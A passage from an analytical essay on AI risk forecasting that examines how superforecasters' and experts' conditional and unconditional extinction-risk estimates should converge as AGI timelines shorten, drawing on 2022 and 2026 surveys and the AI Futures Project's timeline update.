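The general question has no deadline, so expecting HLMI sooner could have raised the unconditional estimates only if earlier arrival made HLMI more dangerous, or if the same news also convinced people who had thought HLMI might never come that it would.

AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, so the results can't show how any one person reacted to the news. Contacting earlier respondents again would help, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019 with people from the 2016 survey. It would be particularly useful to hear from a researcher who in the 2022 survey expected HLMI in 2150 and now expects it in 2040. If that researcher gave a conditional risk of 10% in 2022, their total risk by 2100 should now be close to 10%.

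### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

Superforecasters also now expect AGI sooner. In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, their median probability that AGI would exist before 2100 was 80%. If it does, their median arrival date is 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%). Experts also gave 80%, with a slightly later median date of 2050.

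AGI in that survey meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allowed the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. AGI would count as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agreed that it had.

This is better compared with the 2022 tournament's question about when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which also depends on people recognising AGI. Superforecasters gave that a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. On this comparison, their estimate for 2050 has about doubled, while their estimate for 2100 has hardly changed. Superforecasters also gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in a survey after the tournament, but comparing with that figure would exaggerate the change because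 the survey used a more demanding definition.

The panel's superforecasters aren't necessarily the same people as the tournament's, but the institute can follow individuals across the panel's waves. Panelists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth. They used a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between the groups in nine months.

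Expecting AI to have a bigger impact does not necessarily mean expecting it to be more dangerous. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Superforecasters have moved towards experts on how much AI will matter, but they remain more optimistic about whether it will do good. This is consistent with the tournament's AGI figures, which suggested that superforecasters' low risk estimates in 2022 came mainly from doubts about how dangerous AI would be.

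Their 2022 answers also imply how much their risk estimates should have risen if only their timelines had changed. If their conditional answer was about AI, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% with AGI by 2070 and, by implication, at about 0.11% without it. With a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, that gives a total of 0.225%. The 2026 panel's dates suggest a chance of roughly 60%, which would raise the total to about 0.64% (60% of 1% plus 40% of 0.11%), nearly three times the original figure. The real change in timelines is smaller, though, because the 2026 definition of AGI is looser.

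If superforecasters now give much more than 0.64%, something besides timing has made them more worried. If they still give about 0.2%, either they have become less worried about AGI itself or their 2022 conditional answers were a poor guide to their later views.

The 2022 tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the panel's experts gave 5% in 2026. The lower figure doesn't mean that anyone became less worried, because the two groups are very different. The tournament recruited experts in fields relevant to existential risk, whereas the panel also includes leading AI scientists, economists and people from industry.

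### What happens as arrival gets closer

As a person becomes more confident that advanced AI will arrive, their conditional and unconditional risk estimates must converge. By the law of total probability, the unconditional estimate is an average of the risk with arrival and the risk without it, weighted by the probability of each. The weight on the cases without arrival shrinks as confidence grows, and the two estimates are equal once the person is certain of arrival.

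This will affect some skeptics much more than others. Suppose Nadia and Ben both come to think AGI is 90% likely by 2100 but keep their views about its danger. Nadia's total rises from 0.2% to 18%, the same as Helen's, while Ben's rises from 0.2% to only 0.36%. In 2022 an analyst would have needed the conditional question to tell them apart, but now their unconditional answers would be enough. If Nadia's total stayed low even though she now thought AGI likely, her view of the danger must have changed, and the analyst could ask what had reassured her.

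The amount we can still learn from the conditional question depends on the deadline. The table shows how many times larger than the total a coherent conditional answer could be, based on the earlier upper bound and the superforecasters' answers about AGI.

| Survey and deadline | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk can be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, by 2050 | 21% | 4.8 times the total |
| 2026, by 2047 | About 40% | 2.5 times the total |
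| 2022, by 2100 | 75% | 1.3 times the total |
| 2026, by 2100 | 80% | 1.25 times the total |

Under these easy-to-meet definitions of AGI, there was little room for a difference for arrival by 2100, even in 2022. For arrival by the middle of the century, the room has shrunk by about half. Questions about nearer dates or more demanding kinds of AI are still informative. For example, the panel's experts doubled their estimate for 2100 when they assumed rapid progress by 2030.

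The range of informative dates has become very short at the AI Futures Project. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

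Earlier in the year, the group's members put the chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) would cause human extinction at 10–30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). If someone in the middle of that range, at 20%, thinks AI that outdoes top experts has a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, their estimate of the extinction risk given that arrival can be at most 57%. If they think the chance of arrival is 65%, the limit is 31%. A new estimate of the total risk from the same people would be useful. Most of them presumably expected such AI within a few decades anyway, so a large increase would mean that they think early arrival itself is more dangerous.

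The group's new dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. The group wants companies to pause and governments to agree on limits, and anyone who thinks such a slowdown is likely should give later dates. Multiplying the probabilities implied by the group's dates by a conditional risk would give the risk in a world without a slowdown, not the total risk.

The update also shows how a surprise can make people doubt the reasoning behind a conditional forecast. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. From it they calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's optimistic settings for the speed of progress, their forecasting model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. When they reran the model with that acceleration assumed, its median date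 for the superhuman researcher moved to February 2027.

Instead of simply adopting that date, the forecasters compared it with simpler calculations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or to 2028, and looked for reasons why the model had been wrong. This is sensible, because an event that had a very low probability under a model is evidence against the model as well as an input to it. A skeptic who is surprised by AGI may likewise question the picture of AI behind their conditional answer, and end up with an estimate they could not have given beforehand.

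Not everyone found the METR report so surprising. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many forecasters were only now catching up with evidence they should have acted on months before. If so, surveying people again soon after an advance could make their earlier conditional answers look exaggerated because they haven't absorbed the news yet. The biology experts might have needed to be surveyed several times after o3, not just once.
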